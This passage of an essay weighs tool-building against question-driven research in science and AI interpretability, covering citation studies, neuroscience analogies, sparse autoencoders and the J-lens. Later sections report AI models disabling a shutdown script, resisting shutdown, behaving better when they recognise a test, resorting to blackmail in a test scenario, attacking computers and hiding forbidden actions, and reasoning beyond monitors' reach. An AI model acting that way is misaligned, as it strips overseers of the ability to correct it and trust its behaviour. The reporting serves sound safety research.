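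The difference between methods papers and other papers may have a simpler cause. "We measured protein using Lowry's method" describes what the researchers did, so it doesn't need a "may", and they could write the same sentence about an unreliable instrument. The study also covers only biomedicine and three words.

### How many methods papers succeed

The same study also estimates how common methods papers are overall, which lists of successes don't show. Methods papers made up 18% of the million papers but half of the top thousand. About one methods paper in 370 reached the top thousand, compared with one in 1,700 of the others, a rate about 4.6 times as high.

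This probably overstates the prospects of a new method. Small and colleagues classified a paper as a methods paper if later papers cited it with words like "using" or in their own methods sections. A technique that nobody adopted would rarely be cited that way, so it would tend not to be counted as a method. The sample also left out papers with fewer than ten citing sentences, which must include many failed methods.

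Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026), in *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, avoided this problem by classifying 3.1 million papers from their titles and abstracts. They compared papers at five citation levels, from the top 1% for their field and year to the bottom 1%. Methods papers made up between 30% and 50% of the papers at every level, so many of them are among the least-cited work in science.

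The classification is also imperfect, because its training labels were assigned by journal. Krauss and colleagues trained a program on 20 journals, half of which they treated as publishing methods, and it labelled about 94% of papers correctly. But every article in *Ecological Informatics*, for example, counted as a method. The language model GPT-5, given the same task without examples, matched the labels only 58% of the time. This may be partly because what those journals publish differs from what a reader would call a method.

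They also found that methods papers rose from about 20% of the literature in 1980 to 40% in 2019, and they want funders to reward methods work more. The trend only weakly supports that advice, because a growing supply of methods does not show that science has too few. They attribute much of the rise to cheap computers and software, which made new methods easier to produce as well as more useful.

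### Which papers displace earlier work

A paper can collect thousands of citations without changing what anyone else cites. The disruption index, also called the CD index, is meant to capture the difference. *Disruptive Research?* explains how it works. Each later paper scores 1 if it cites the new paper but none of the new paper's references, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the references. The index is the average:

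*D = (a − b) ÷ (a + b + c)*

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are the numbers of later papers with scores of 1, −1 and 0. Suppose a new method and a new theory each have ten later papers to score:

| Later papers that cite | New method | New theory |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new paper (*a*) | 6 | 2 |
| The new paper and its references (*b*) | 2 | 6 |
| Only its references (*c*) | 2 | 2 |
| Citations to the new paper | 8 | 8 |
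| Disruption index | 0.4 | −0.4 |

Both have eight citations, but most people who cite the method no longer cite the work it came from.

In *What Types of Novelty Are Most Disruptive?*, Leahey, Lee and Funk (2023) applied the index to papers whose authors had written about them for Citation Classics, a series of essays on highly cited work. They analysed the essays to judge whether each paper's novelty lay in its methods, theories or results. New methods tended to make a paper more disruptive and new theories less so, while new results had no robust effect.

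That seems to support Freeman Dyson's view that new tools start more revolutions than new concepts do. But the result may come from the same citing habits that put Lowry first. A laboratory that copies DNA with PCR has good reason to cite the PCR paper and little reason to cite earlier research on DNA-copying enzymes, even though none of that research is obsolete. By contrast, a laboratory testing a new theory of memory will usually also cite the findings the theory explains. And when a method does displace earlier work, it may only replace an older method, without changing what anyone believes.

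The sample is another problem, because every Citation Classic was a success. The index is also disputed. Leibel and Bornmann (2024) warn that calculating it involves many hidden choices, and recommend repeating an analysis with different ones. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (Newig et al., 2026) reassesses the best-known result based on the index, that papers in all major fields have become less disruptive over several decades.

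### The tools behind the Nobel prizes

In *Discovery tools*, the philosopher of science Alexander Krauss (2026) studied major discoveries instead of citations. He examined all 533 discoveries that won Nobel prizes in science from 1901 to 2022, and 149 of them (28%) were methods. He also identified the ten tools that contributed to the most later discoveries, including the electron microscope, X-ray diffraction, the laser and PCR. Each of the ten led to at least four later Nobel-winning discoveries.

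In *Predictable serendipity*, Krauss uses more than 750 major discoveries to argue that many supposedly lucky ones depended on new tools. This is better evidence than a handful of anecdotes, because he chose the discoveries by a fixed rule rather than to fit his thesis. But a tool can be necessary for a discovery without having prompted it. Saying that the electron microscope "sparked" a discovery requires judging how much credit belongs to the microscope and how much to its user's question.

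Krauss's earlier work suggests that major discoveries usually involved a question. Krauss (2024), in *Redefining the scientific method*, found that 25% of major discoveries since 1900 lacked at least one of three features of the textbook scientific method: observation, experiment and hypothesis testing. He presents this as a challenge to the textbook account, but the other 75% had all three features, so at least that share involved testing a hypothesis.

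Neither finding gives a success rate, since prize records leave out the instruments that sparked no discovery.

### What happens to ordinary tools

A survey of biology software gives some idea of how ordinary tools fare. In 2019 Serghei Mangul and colleagues checked 36,702 programs and other online resources described in biology papers published from 2005 to 2017. Almost 28% were no longer available at the web address in the original paper. They also tried to install 98 programs. About half were easy to install, but they could not get 28% to work.

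The figures show that a published tool needs maintenance, which a grant for building it may not cover. They don't show which tools failed, since a tool with a dead link may have been moved by its makers or replaced by a better one after years of use, and a tool with a working link may have no users.

Citation counts can miss uses of even a popular program. *Challenges of measuring the impact of software* (2018) traces references to lme4, a statistics package. Some authors cited its download page, and others cited papers or other documents about it. Of 105 papers that cited one of the less popular items, at most seven also cited either of the two most popular ones. Around 2014 and 2015 a new paper became the official reference and citations to the download page declined, so anyone tracking only that page might have concluded that people were giving up the software.

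### Ten tools and one success

*Characterizing the highly cited articles* (2018) gives the usual rule of thumb that about 20% of papers receive more than 80% of citations. If the benefits of tools are similarly uneven, building tools can be worthwhile on average even if the typical tool isn't worth building.

Suppose ten tools each take 12 months of work to build. Nine of them save their users a total of two months each, and the tenth becomes a standard method and saves 282 months. The mean is

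*(9 × 2 + 282) ÷ 10 = 30 months*

The mean return on building a tool is 30 months, two and a half times the 12 months spent building it, but the median return is only two months.

Both figures are correct, and which one matters depends on who is deciding. A funder that pays for all ten tools spends 120 months and saves 300. If each new tool independently has a one-in-ten chance of becoming the big success, a laboratory that builds only one has a 90% chance of losing most of its investment. A funder that supports ten has a 35% chance of getting no big success, and one that supports 30 has about a 4% chance.

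The mean also depends almost entirely on the rarest result. If the successful tool saved 100 months instead of 282, the ten together would save 118 months but take 120 to build, so they would no longer be worth building. The mean may also be hard to estimate from past experience. Someone who looked at ten randomly chosen tools would have a 35% chance of seeing no big success and might conclude that tools aren't worth building, while someone who looked only at famous tools would expect every tool to save 282 months.

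### Where to put the next grant

These data give an interpretability funder some reason to support several cheap attempts at general-purpose tools instead of one expensive attempt, and to save money for maintaining the tools that people adopt. Small's work suggests that the funder could identify those tools by counting the papers that report "using" them in their methods sections, not those that only mention them as related work.

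The funder cannot use these data to decide how to divide money between tools and questions, because the data classify papers by what the research produced and the dispute is about what researchers should aim for. The biologists who described channelrhodopsin-2 mainly wanted to understand an alga, but a citation study could easily count their paper as a methods paper. Conversely, a grant to build an instrument may lead only to a paper about what its makers found with an early version.

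None of these studies compares funded tool projects with funded question projects of the same cost. The BRAIN Initiative's evaluators came closer by comparing its computational tools with ordinary grants, but they did not match the two groups by cost. A proper comparison would take grants of similar size from the same years, sort them by the aims stated in the proposals and follow them all. It would also need a measure of success other than citations, because a tool can be cited more than an equally valuable answer just by being used more often.

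## How neural networks differ from brains as objects of study

Even a perfect comparison of biologists' grants could mislead an interpretability funder, because biologists have to pay for much that neural network researchers get for free. Chris Olah listed these advantages in a 2021 note, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*. He observed that after decades of research, countless brilliant neuroscientists had only started to understand the brain, and he urged interpretability researchers to exploit their advantages "as ruthlessly as possible". Some of the advantages strengthen the case for tools, and others help people who start from questions or want a catalogue.

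### What comes free

A researcher can record, without noise, how every neuron in a neural network responds to millions of inputs, and can return later to the same unchanged neurons. The network's file also contains the sign and strength of every connection, which even a finished connectome lacks. Networks that recognise images reuse the same weights at every position in the picture, so they have fewer distinct neurons to study. By Olah's count, the early visual layers of one such network, InceptionV1, have about 1,000 neurons, while the first visual area of the human cortex has about 150 million. A small team can examine 1,000 neurons one by one, but not all the neurons of a large language model.

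Interpretability researchers therefore have little use for equivalents of the electrodes, microscopes and wiring maps that neuroscientists paid for. They lack tools for analysis, which neuroscientists also need. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a relative of the sparse autoencoder that separates a dopamine neuron's response into one part for an event's value and another for how much the event stands out. People still have to label the parts, and Ba asks whether these parts are the true components. Being able to observe a network freely makes analysis tools more useful, but it doesn't show whether their results are right.

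Experiments on a network also repeat exactly, and everyone can study an identical copy. Olah and his collaborators all knew that neuron 4c:447 in InceptionV1 detects cars. Neuroscientists soon lose access to any neuron they study, and nobody else can examine that same neuron in another animal. Having identical copies of a network favours cataloguers, because their labels apply to every copy. Quick experiments also help people who start from questions, since they can test a poor idea and drop it the same day.

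Changing a network is just as easy. Some of Olah's colleagues rewrote a large part of one from scratch and replaced the original with their version. This is a demanding test of an explanation, because someone who understands what a part computes should be able to write a replacement. Being able to change a network suits researchers with a specific claim to test, but it also helps cataloguers, who can remove each feature and record the effect next to its label.

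When researchers don't know what an artificial neuron detects, they can start with an image of random noise and adjust it until the neuron responds strongly. Olah argued that anything in the final image must be there because it raised the neuron's activity. Hu and colleagues cite later evidence that such images can be only weakly related to what the network computes.

Researchers can also know what data a network learned from and what its training rewarded, at least when its developers publish this. The scientists who modelled the fly's visual system needed decades of earlier research to choose a task for their model, whereas language models begin by learning to predict the next word. But researchers can infer little about any one part of a model from that objective, because it applies to the whole model.

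Finally, a network is its own exact simulation, so interpretability researchers already have the kind of instrument Henry Markram wanted to build. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare these researchers to a physicist who can see and move every atom, yet they find that understanding "remains elusive". They argue that the field depends on an unproven conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise to new cases. If that conjecture is false, better instruments won't help much, and better questions won't either.

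### Models that soon go out of date

Olah's group could accumulate knowledge about InceptionV1 because its members kept studying the same network. Developers now replace their leading language models within months, and a tool trained on one model's activations usually does not fit the next. Suppose a tool costs *c* months of work and takes *t* months to build, for a model that people will study for *T* months from the day the work starts. If the finished tool saves its users *v* months of work every month, it is worth building when

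*v(T − t) > c*

If three people take four months to build a tool, they put in 12 person-months of work. If researchers study the model for ten months, including the time spent building the tool, they can use the tool for six months, so it must save two person-months of work each month to make up for the work of building it. If the same three people can build it in one month, that takes three person-months and leaves nine months of use, so the tool needs to save only a third of a person-month each month.

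The BRAIN Initiative's planners set aside five years mainly for developing technology, but an interpretability team can often write and try out a software tool in weeks. A tool built quickly takes less work and can be used for longer before the models change. This favours building small tools and abandoning those that fail over a ten-year programme like the BRAIN Initiative, which would outlast many generations of models.

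Biologists deal with a similar problem by choosing one species, such as the worm *C. elegans*, and studying it for decades. Interpretability researchers can do the same with an old open model, but safety decisions concern the models people use now, so the findings need to carry over to those models. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size, even when different components carried it out. If this is common, an explanation of the algorithm will remain useful longer than a list of one model's features.

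AI agents can now write much of the code for a tool and run experiments with it, so building tools and investigating questions both take less work. Sharkey and colleagues listed automating interpretability research among the field's open problems in 2025. Agents probably help most when a program can score their work, for instance by measuring how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations. That favours tool-building, but Heap and colleagues used random networks to show how misleading such scores can be, so someone still has to judge whether a result explains anything.

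Some researchers also believe they have little time. In 2026 Olah spoke by video to Cosyne, a large neuroscience conference. According to an attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), he asked for help with language models, which are easier to study than brains, and said the audience had "two to three years" to influence AI's impact, though the attendee could not remember what was supposed to happen after that.

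A catalogue that takes ten years to prove useful would be worth little under such a deadline. For optogenetics, CRISPR and GFP, the last step alone took two to five years. Software is faster, but a short deadline still favours adapting methods that already work and asking questions whose answers would change a decision about safety. If Olah's estimate is too short, though, a field that funded only work with quick returns would have neglected slower work that it had time to finish.

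### Why circuits are hard to find

Perfect access does not remove every obstacle that neuroscientists face. Suppose a researcher wants the smallest group of neurons that can make a network refuse the Python question on its own. A network with *n* neurons contains

*2ⁿ*

possible groups. A computer that tested a million groups a second would need about 36 years to try them all for 50 neurons, and about 36,500 years for 60.

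A cleverer search might not have to try every group. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, examined how much cleverness can achieve. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, simple layered networks that also form part of most language models. Given a network *M*, an input *x* and a maximum size *u*, the task is to find a circuit *C* that satisfies

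*|C| ≤ u and C(x) = M(x)*

In other words, the circuit has at most *u* neurons and gives the same output as the whole network. They proved that this task is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can solve every case in a time that stays manageable as networks grow. Other questions about the same networks are harder or easier:

| Question | Difficulty in the worst case |
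|---|---|
| Which neurons respond to these inputs but not to those? | Easy |
| Which small circuit gives the right output for one input? | Hard |
| Which small circuit gives the right output for every possible input? | Harder still |
| Which circuit of any size gives the right output for one input and contains a neuron it cannot lose? | Easy |
| Does the output survive the loss of any neurons on a given list? | Manageable if the list is short |

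The hard questions remain hard even when the network has few layers or when researchers accept a circuit that is only close to the smallest possible. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) also found that such difficulty remains after researchers overcome the practical obstacles to studying a system.

The fourth question is easy because a researcher can switch off neurons one by one until the output changes. It must change at some step, because the whole network gives the right output and an empty one normally does not. The neurons left just before that step form a working circuit, and the next neuron removed is one that the circuit needs. For 60 neurons, this takes at most 60 tests. But the circuit may also contain many neurons it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues think a well-known automated method, which removes components whose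 loss makes little difference, often finds circuits of this kind. That would help explain why the method's circuits can include unneeded components, or match the network on test prompts but fail on others.

The table shows that finding neurons that respond selectively is easy, which helps cataloguers, but finding the smallest circuit that explains a behaviour is hard. A hypothesis makes that search easier by narrowing it. If a researcher suspects ten neurons, a computer can test all 1,024 combinations of them, however large the rest of the network is.

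These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far suggests otherwise. The Transmitter's *Trading places* states the result more strongly, saying that the search requires exponentially many interventions even for an approximate answer, and it leaves out the easier questions. Adolfi and colleagues write that their findings "should not paralyze" the field, and they recommend designing questions around a well-defined use. *Trading places* is right, however, that knowing every connection and weight does not make all circuits easy to find.

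### Crediting the wrong part

Researchers often conclude that a component is responsible for a behaviour because changing the component changes the behaviour. The Transmitter warns that this can produce "localization illusions", in which an intervention leads researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part of a network.

Suppose a model's activations include two numbers. The first is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second is 0 for every request, but the model would refuse if something raised it. A researcher tests the direction that raises both numbers equally by shifting a harmless request's activations along it until they match a harmful request's position in that direction. The harmless request's numbers change from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the model refuses. The researcher concludes that the model uses this direction to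 recognise harm. But the second number is always 0 in normal use, so real refusals must have another cause.

Changing a model's output by editing weights in one part of it does not prove that the part is responsible for that output. The Transmitter reports that researchers can also change the output in specific ways by editing weights outside the part they had identified as responsible.

Neuroscientists can credit the wrong region for a different reason, which Bence Ölveczky's group at Harvard discovered by chance. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the group had trained rats to press a lever in a certain pattern, which they could not do when a drug silenced part of their motor cortex. Ölveczky then accidentally damaged that part in one rat and decided to destroy the region with a toxin. Ten days later, without any practice,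 the rat still pressed the lever correctly.

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found the mechanism in the zebra finches that Hu and colleagues cite. A region called Nif excites another region, HVC, which controls the timing of the song. When the team silenced Nif in five birds, the birds were singing something like a young bird's babble within about 20 minutes. The team destroyed Nif in five other birds, which sang almost normally when they started singing again two days later.

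Recordings from HVC explained the difference. Suddenly losing Nif's signals left HVC too quiet to run through its usual sequence, but HVC's background activity returned within hours and the song was back to normal by the second day. A computer model suggests that HVC's neurons became easier to excite, which made up for the missing signals. Otchy and colleagues call a region like Nif "permissive", meaning that other circuits need its input to work normally but it does not supply the information for the song.

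### Compensation after damage

Recovery can also hide what a component does. *Methods matter* describes two brain regions that can each trigger quick eye movements. Animals soon recover from permanently losing either region, but not from losing both. Removing one region at a time would make both look unimportant, as with the redundant neurons that Shapley values can detect. Recovery also doesn't mean that the original mechanism has returned. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many inhibitory neurons in finches' HVC. The birds sang badly for 30 to 90 days and then recovered, but some HVC activity remained abnormal.

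Language models can compensate for damage immediately, without any change to their weights. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disable one attention layer, which moves information between words, another layer makes up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that encourages backups by randomly switching off parts of the model during training.

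Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. A model gives each possible next word a score, and a head's direct effect is what it adds to the correct word's score without going through other components. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with its output from unrelated text and calculated

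*self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect*

If a head's direct effect falls by 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3.

Part of the repair comes from a routine step in the arithmetic. Before a model calculates its scores, it divides its activations by a number *S* that reflects their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so *S* falls to *S′* and everything that remains counts for more:

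*change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect*

If the original score is 15, the ratio *S/S′* is 1.02, and the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51, or −0.21. In this invented case, a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the drop in the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair in real models.

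Some of the rest comes from neurons in later layers that normally cancel part of what the head adds, and cancel less when the head stops adding it. Only a few neurons do this for any one prompt, and which ones do it changes with the prompt. The amount of repair also varies widely, and sometimes the model predicts the next word better without the head.

Hu and colleagues treat the finches and the language models as the same problem, because in both the result of an intervention depends partly on how the rest of the system responds. But silencing Nif makes it look more important to the song than it is, while self-repair makes an attention head look less important than it is.

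Simply removing a head mixes the effect of losing it with any compensation by later components. Unlike neuroscientists, interpretability researchers can separate the two by holding all the later components fixed while they remove the head, then releasing those components to see how much they compensate. Rushing and Nanda isolated the scaling step this way by freezing everything after the head except the division by *S*. Being able to separate these effects is a good reason to build better tools for intervening in networks.

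### Borrowing with conditions

*Trading places* doubts that neuroscience has much to offer interpretability. It points out that neuroscientists' tools can fail on even modestly complex circuits, as the microprocessor study showed, and that neuroscientists keep using them largely because they have nothing better. If the tools work poorly on brains, interpretability researchers have little reason to expect them to work better on neural networks.

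Two papers from 2026 propose borrowing the precautions neuroscientists have learned to take. Hu and colleagues want researchers to choose interventions for which rival explanations predict different results. They give the example of mice that have to wait before making a movement. While a mouse waits, both halves of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait was over. Each side could therefore keep the plan going and restore it in the other, which nobody could have learned by silencing only one.

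Hu and colleagues also advise researchers to treat their choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis that could be wrong. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) had similarly proposed that researchers first decide which level a question concerns and then pick the tool. Both approaches are closer to starting from a question than to building tools first.

*A Path Already Walked* (2026) is more favourable to tools. It suggests borrowing statistics from network neuroscience, which treats the brain as a graph of connected points. A language model has no single obvious graph, so researchers would first have to state what the points are, what counts as a connection, which prompts they used and what behaviour the graph should predict. They would also need a null model, a randomised graph for comparison.

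One of its proposed tests looks for a "rich club", a group of highly connected points that are also closely connected to one another:

*Φₙₒᵣₘ(k) = Φ(k) ÷ Φᵣₐₙ𝒹(k)*

Here *Φ(k)* measures how densely the points with more than *k* connections link to each other, and *Φᵣₐₙ𝒹(k)* is the same measure in randomised graphs where each point keeps its number of connections. Well-connected points often link to each other by chance, so only a ratio above 1 suggests a real club. The paper lists eight such tests, with the result that would count against each. It reports no experiments on language models and warns that the choice of prompts, thresholds or null model could change the answer.

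The objections in *Trading places* apply less to these precautions than to the tools. A null model guards against mistaking chance for structure in a network as well as in a brain. But neither 2026 paper shows that its advice leads to better explanations. *A Path Already Walked* proposes a small first trial, with two or three model families and one fixed set of prompts, to test whether a graph predicts a model's behaviour better than a simple count of its components. If it does not, researchers will know before they build a larger set of tools around the idea.

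## What interpretability's own tool-building has yielded

Interpretability researchers have already built a large set of tools, called sparse autoencoders (SAEs), on the idea that each neuron in a network mixes several concepts and that a second network can separate them. Laboratories worked heavily on SAEs from 2023, but Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both since changed their approach.

### How an SAE learns

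An SAE learns from many millions of activations that researchers record while a model reads ordinary text. For each list of activations *x*, the first half of the SAE calculates a strength *fⱼ*, which is zero or more, for every feature *j*. The second half has a direction *dⱼ* for each feature and adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths:

*x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …*

Here *x̂* is the rebuilt version of *x*, and *b* is a constant list of numbers. Training adjusts both halves to make this loss as small as possible:

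*L = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)*

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second adds a penalty, *λ*, for every unit of feature strength, so using a feature lowers the loss only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Suppose *λ* is 0.1, and three features with a total strength of 6 leave an error of 1.0. The loss is then 1.6. A fourth feature with a strength of 2 that reduced the error to 0.9 would raise the loss to 1.7, so training would tend to leave it at zero. If it reduced the error to 0.7, the loss would fall to 1.5. Engineers also fix the length of the directions. Otherwise, shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction would lower the loss without making the features sparser.

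Some newer SAEs drop the sparsity penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest features; Heap and colleagues kept 32. Neither version rewards a feature for matching a human concept or for playing a part in the model's computation. Researchers hoped to get such features anyway, because only a few concepts are relevant to any one passage of text.

### A score that was hard to interpret

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues there wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had hoped SAEs would give a readable version of any activation, which would have made many other tasks in the field much easier.

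They measured progress mainly by how well an SAE rebuilt the activations with a given number of active features. A common way to do this is to put the rebuilt activations back into the model and see how much worse it predicts text:

*loss recovered = (E₀ − Eₛ) ÷ (E₀ − E)*

*E* is the model's normal prediction error, *Eₛ* is its error with the rebuilt activations, and *E₀* is its error when zeros replace the activations. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0, the SAE recovers 95% of the loss. But the missing 5% could be spread thinly over everything the model does, or it could include the signal a safety researcher needs.

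The team found designs that improved such scores, and showed that SAEs still worked on very large models. It could not say how small the error had to be, or what a smaller error would make possible. Looking back on the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, an influential 2023 Anthropic paper on SAEs, the researchers felt they had learned little about whether the method would fulfil its purpose.

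### SAEs on practical tasks

The team learned more when it tested SAEs on specific tasks. An ordinary probe can use every number in the activations, so it may come to rely on accidental patterns in its training data, such as the format of the prompts. The researchers expected a probe limited to a few SAE features to have fewer such patterns to rely on, and so to work better on text unlike its training data, but this prediction was mostly wrong. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. Google DeepMind cites one partial exception, a study in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information but did worse on English-only data.

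SAEs did better when nobody had specified what to look for. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, whom the team supervised, were using them to study why models make up facts. They came across features that were active on the name of a person or thing only if the model knew something about it, and others that were active only if it didn't. Steering with these features could make a model invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, or admit ignorance about a simple question. The search hadn't involved refusing or inventing answers, so the effect on behaviour was a real test of what the features represented.

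In another experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked colleagues who did not know the goal to find it. SAEs helped, but the colleagues also had a dataset that included some of the suspicious documents used to instil the goal, so part of the task resembled an elaborate document search. A method closely related to SAEs helped reveal that models sometimes plan ahead. These successes were selected in hindsight, so they show that SAEs can reveal surprising things, but not how often they do.

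The team concluded that SAEs are powerful for this kind of discovery, but that researchers who already know what they want to study do better by collecting examples of it. It cut back its SAE research because the results did not justify how much the field was investing. Biologists had a similar experience with the fly's wiring diagram, which was good for browsing, but they also needed a task or recordings to explain what a circuit does.

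### Simple methods and short deadlines

*A Pragmatic Vision* also proposes a different way to choose projects. A team starts with a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as being able to test future models that recognise when someone is testing them. Those models do not exist yet, so the team picks a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. By Google DeepMind's standard, a proxy task is good if succeeding at it would convince the researchers that they had got closer.

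*A Pragmatic Vision* recommends that researchers try the easiest methods first, including changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering. They should develop a new method only after the standard ones have failed on the task, and then compare it with those methods. *A Pragmatic Vision* also welcomes work on shared datasets and software once researchers have identified what is slowing their research.

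One of the team's own investigations shows that simple methods can sometimes explain a model's behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before the model had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like an AI resisting human control. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. They stopped there, without looking inside the network. Another group later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation does not cover every model.

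The programme allows exploratory projects driven by curiosity, but limits their time. The team aims to find out within two weeks whether such a project is working. Researchers who have found something should then look for a proxy task that tests it, even if they only think of the task afterwards. Correctly predicting what an intervention will do is enough. If they have no such task and want to continue, they should extend the project only once, with a second time limit.

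### Steering Claude during an audit

The main example in *A Pragmatic Vision* is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In the company's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one, so the tests could no longer show how it would behave when it thought the situation was real.

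A team led by Jack Lindsey computed a steering direction for awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not produce a better one. Google DeepMind's researchers say they would have predicted in 2024 that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the same audit to argue for proxy tasks.

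The 8% is hard to interpret because the direction might have contained something related to bad behaviour as well as awareness of the test. Subtracting it could then have caused the misconduct instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened, but they think it is important to check. One check would be to steer equally far in unrelated directions and see whether the rate rises as much.

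### Curiosity without a deadline

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important science. He argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the biggest breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before working them out, especially if they had considered only plans that would succeed within ten years.

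This is a fair point about theories, and biologists who studied algae or hot springs could not have predicted optogenetics or PCR either. But people remember Newton and Darwin, like the famous tools, because they succeeded. Google DeepMind's researchers accept that undirected science may produce the most important insights, but disagree about how much of it to do. They want some of the field to pursue it, but think that too many interpretability researchers already do because they enjoy it. They admit that they find it hard to judge how the field divides its time.

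Lindsey's more practical objection is that objective tasks are useful for checking a result at the end but not much help during the research. The audit began with curiosity about what would happen if researchers steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. When they did, the model resorted to blackmail more often in a test scenario. Steering along several other directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but didn't increase blackmail, so a team that had optimised for silence about the test might have stopped too early. The audit, the best example of the pragmatic approach, was therefore partly a product of open exploration.

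Another project that Lindsey supervised, led by Christina Lu, began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers tried things for a month or two before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character. This gave them their first concrete task, which was to test whether steering along the direction made the model harder to manipulate. A two-week limit with one two-week extension might have ended the project before they found the direction. Google DeepMind replies that Lindsey's team can work with looser limits because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more left to discover.

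### When the proxy becomes the target

A proxy task can mislead as badly as an SAE's loss. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that only catches a model when it writes something like "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a test made of such cases and miss every lie by a model that plans its deception without saying so. As with screening protein variants, trying more methods on the same proxy task makes a team more likely to pick a method that exploits the task's peculiarities. Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal, and to test their methods on different data.

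The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a broader complaint. Methods that look inside a network take more resources to use than methods that only read its output, but researchers using a shared proxy task judge both by the same score. The work that scores best survives, whether or not it has explained anything. This danger is real, though the pragmatic programme allows for tasks that test understanding, such as predicting the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from deceiving someone. A funder who wants explanations has to choose tasks of that kind, because a steering vector can score well on other tasks without anyone knowing why it works.

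### Anthropic's change of priorities

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of a "tantalizing possibility" of understanding the inner workings of AI systems before they became overwhelmingly powerful. Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued that goal by trying to break networks into readable components and describe how they work together. Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also continues basic research, but at several levels of detail.

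Reading a model's written reasoning may stop working as a way to catch problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other systems have also attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did such things.

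The first reason complicates the advice to start with simple methods. Nanda's team explained Gemini's behaviour by reading its reasoning, but this would fail on a model that reached its decision without writing anything down. A team that waited for that failure before building a replacement could be left with no working method. This is a good argument for building an instrument early. The instrument also has a stated purpose, which SAEs lacked when researchers were mainly improving their reconstruction scores.

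### Turning activity into words

The replacements that Anthropic favours put a model's internal activity into words. In one project, Anthropic trained Claude to translate its activations into readable text. Another tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, lists the words that an intermediate layer's activations are inclined to make the model produce. An older tool, the logit lens, treats those activations as if they came from the final layer and gives each word a score:

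*scores = Wx*

*W* is the table of numbers the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for words. Earlier layers may represent concepts differently, so the J-lens first applies a correction, *J*:

*scores = WJx*

*J* records how small changes at the earlier layer alter the final one, averaged over many positions in many texts. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* gives the example of asking a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model can answer "eight" without writing "spider", but the lens is supposed to show "spider" at the layers between input and output.

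Researchers are still working out when the J-lens can be trusted. Some positions in a text add a lot of noise to the average. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate correction for each and learns to ignore the clusters that give poor results. This version revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that, on these much older and smaller models, the original did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. A tool that works on a current model but fails on an old one can still be useful, but its users need to check it again on each new model.

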